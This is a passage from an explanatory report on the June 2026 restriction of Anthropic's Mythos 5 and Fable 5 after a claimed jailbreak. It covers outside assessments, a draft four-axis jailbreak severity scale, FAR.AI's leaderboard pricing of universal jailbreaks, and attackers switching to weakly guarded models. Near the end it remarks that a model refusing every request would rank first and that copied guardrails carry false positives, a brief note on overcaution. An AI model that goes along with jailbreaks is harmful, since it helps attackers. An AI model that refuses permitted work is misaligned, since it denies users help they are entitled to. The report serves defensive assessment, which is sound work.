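The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

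Three outside assessments support Anthropic. Moussouris reviewed the report, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave a favourable opinion that Anthropic says covered both the old and the new guardrails. FAR.AI's tests, run about two weeks after Fable 5 returned, are the most independent, but they used chat requests rather than the kind of long programming task in which the bypass occurred.

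The evidence on the other side is the order and the hacker's jailbreak claim, which Anthropic disputed soon after the launch. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* describes such claims and denials as a predictable part of every major release.

Anthropic objected that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all releases of new leading models would stop. AISI found jailbreaks in every system it tested, which supports this objection. But a government that hears of a jailbreak can't know on the first day how serious it is, and in June 2026 the industry had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity.

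### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic is drafting its severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Each level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), should be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores on the scale's four axes gives a provisional level.

| Axis | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
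|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, do the same | Output at an expert's level, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

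The first axis concerns skill in hacking, and the third concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak could help expert hackers a great deal and still be hard for them to use.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without considering the other axes. The Amazon technique gets this rating if we accept Anthropic's tests, in which other available models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration. The other axes would have made it look more severe, because it worked on several flaws and it takes little skill to think of asking a model to fix some code. If Fable 5 had been the only model able to find those flaws, these scores would have raised the level.

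The assessor may raise the provisional level but never lower it. The assessor might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak reveals a new, critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to block a jailbreak.

The result depends mostly on the comparison with existing tools, so it matters who makes it. In June, Anthropic ran the comparison and published the result while its own model was offline. It named GPT-5.5 as an equally able model on the first day but took more than two weeks to produce a fuller list. A government or an independent laboratory could run the same tasks on the same models, which would make a score of zero much more convincing. The draft covers only cybersecurity, so it offers no way to rate a jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon.

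### Whether attackers move to the weakest model

A severity score that measures capability gain against existing tools depends partly on how well other companies guard their models. If an attacker can already use a badly guarded model for the same purpose, jailbreaking a better-guarded one adds little, so the severity score for that jailbreak falls even though the better-guarded model's guardrails have not changed.

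*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* similarly concludes that security depends on the weakest capable models an attacker can reach, because an attacker refused by one model will probably try others until they give up, someone notices them or a model complies. At the prices FAR.AI measured, someone who fails on Fable 5 could move to Grok 4.5 and expect to find a universal jailbreak for about $58.

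FAR.AI tested models and did not observe attackers, so we can only guess how often attackers switch models. Some may not know which model is weakest, and they risk being caught each time they try a new service. But FAR.AI now publishes a ranking, and the difference in price is large enough to make switching worthwhile for anyone who has FAR.AI's software or something similar.

An attacker who switches to a model that is easier to jailbreak may not have to give up much capability. In the red-teaming competition that Davies used, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. The UK AI Security Institute reports that some recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours to break.

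Switching to another model works less well when only one model has the ability the attacker wants. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. If so, a jailbroken Grok could not replace it for the hardest attacks, and Fable 5's guardrails restrict an ability that attackers can't get elsewhere. For a task that many models do equally well, such as writing a phishing email, one company's guardrails make almost no difference.

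This advantage lasts only until a badly guarded model becomes equally capable. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it in practice. Suppose a company releases a well-guarded model in January and a competitor releases an equally capable but badly guarded one in March. Defenders then have two months to prepare, even if the first company's guardrails hold for years. An equally capable open model would also end the buffer.

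FAR.AI argues that the companies at the bottom of its ranking could close the gap with defences that others already use and have described publicly. That would lengthen the buffer and raise the price for unskilled attackers. But Timm and colleagues think the strongest guardrails they tested took more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. The leaderboard ranks models only by how well they resist attacks, so a model that refused every request would come first. A company that copied Fable 5's guardrails to improve its rank would probably also copy many of their false positives.
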